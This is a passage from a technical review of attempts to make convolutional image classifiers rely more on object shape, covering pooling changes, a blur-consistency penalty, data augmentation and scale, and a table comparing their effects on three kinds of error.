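Wider pooling raised accuracy slightly on silhouettes and traffic signs, by about 7 of 1,400 silhouettes and 16 of 953 signs. It did not help with sketches, and it lowered accuracy on dog breeds by 12.8 points. Sawada and colleagues inferred a shift towards shape from these accuracies but did not test it with cue-conflict pictures. A change that only disrupted fine detail would also lower accuracy most on dog breeds. Wider filters improved accuracy on sketches and silhouettes more than wider pooling did, but lowered it even further on dog breeds.

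In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective instead. They blurred the input to each of the first three convolutional layers and penalised any difference between the layer's responses to the blurred and original inputs, $a'$ and $a$:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + 0.2\,\text{mean}\left[(a-a')^2\right]$$

where the mean is over all values in a layer and the penalties of the three layers add up. The idea is that features which survive blurring depend more on shape. They trained a ResNet-18 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 and tested it on 19 alterations. Average accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 68.6%. It improved from 70.9% to 72.8% on blurred pictures, fell from 51.5% to 49.6% on noisy ones, and fell from 53.8% to 52.6% under contrast changes. A network that practises ignoring blur should get better at blurred pictures whether or not it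 learns more about shape, and Ranabhat and colleagues left the measurement of shape bias for later work.

Another approach keeps most of a network's activations at zero, which earlier research found to promote shape-sensitive features, according to *ODF-Net* (2026).

### More data or more varied data

A larger training set can improve a network without changing its shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper mention a ResNet-50 that was also trained on 100 million photographs from outside ImageNet. It performed better overall, but its shape bias was 21%, the same as the standard version's.

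Adding variation to training images can help more than adding images. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepAugment with AugMix made networks more robust to corruptions than training on 1,000 times as much labelled data. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) points out that some networks trained on huge collections from Instagram and Google did better on ImageNet-R than any network trained with DeepAugment. Those collections may contain many renditions, however.

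Training on distorted pictures helps less when the test pictures differ in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested networks on new kinds of photographs of shopfronts and clothing, and found that no method helped consistently across their tests. *ImageNet-D* (2024) used an image generator to show objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. On these pictures, networks given stylised training, AugMix or DeepAugment did about as well as those given standard training, or worse, whereas pretraining on a larger dataset helped. If stylised training taught networks to recognise objects by shape whatever their surface, it should have helped here too.

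### Interventions and the three kinds of error

The next table shows how these methods affect the three kinds of error from 2014. The last three rows repeat earlier results from training on the kind of picture being tested. Each cell gives the result before and after the change, and a dash means that no test was found. The figures are accuracies, except for corruption errors, where lower is better. The networks and tests differ between rows, so only the two figures within a cell can be compared.

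| Change | Small objects | Colour or contrast | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | – | Corruption error: contrast 71.4% → 66.4%, brightness 56.6% → 57.8% | ImageNet-R: 36.2% → 41.6% |
| Edge maps | – | All 15 alterations: 64.7% → 62.0% | – |
| Colour distortion | – | – | ImageNet-Sketch: 22.4% → 28.1% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | – | All 19 alterations: 41.1% → 59.5% | ImageNet-R: 36.2% → 46.8% |
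| Wider max-pooling | – | – | Sketches: 54.5% → 53.6% |
| Penalty on blur-sensitive features | – | Contrast: 53.8% → 52.6% | – |
| Instagram pictures | – | Corruption error, all 15 alterations: 66.6% → 51.7% | ImageNet-R: 42.5% → 75.8% |
| Photographs of varied contrast | – | 15% contrast: 40% → 74% | – |
| Pasted objects of varied size and background | Random backgrounds: 11.8% → 54.6% | – | – |
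| Renditions in CLIP's training data | – | – | Seven test sets: 17.8% → 42.1% |

Some of the largest gains came from training networks on the same kinds of pictures they were tested on, but these gains are weak evidence about whether the networks learned more about the structure of objects. Training on stylised images gives better evidence about renditions because it used no real drawings or statues. It improved results on ImageNet-R, but only slightly.

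There is almost no evidence on whether training for shape reduces errors on small objects. Stylised training improved object detection, but Geirhos and colleagues did not report the results by object size. Even if a network improved on small objects, better use of shape might not be the reason. For example, when Hermann and colleagues required training crops to cover at least 64% of the picture, they also limited how much training magnified objects. For square photographs and the standard test crop, objects would then appear in testing at 0.91 to 1.14 times their training size, instead of as little as a third of it. Testing the stylised-trained networks on objects pasted at several sizes, both on their own and on random backgrounds, would show whether learning to ignore texture helps when an object covers only a few cells of the final grid.
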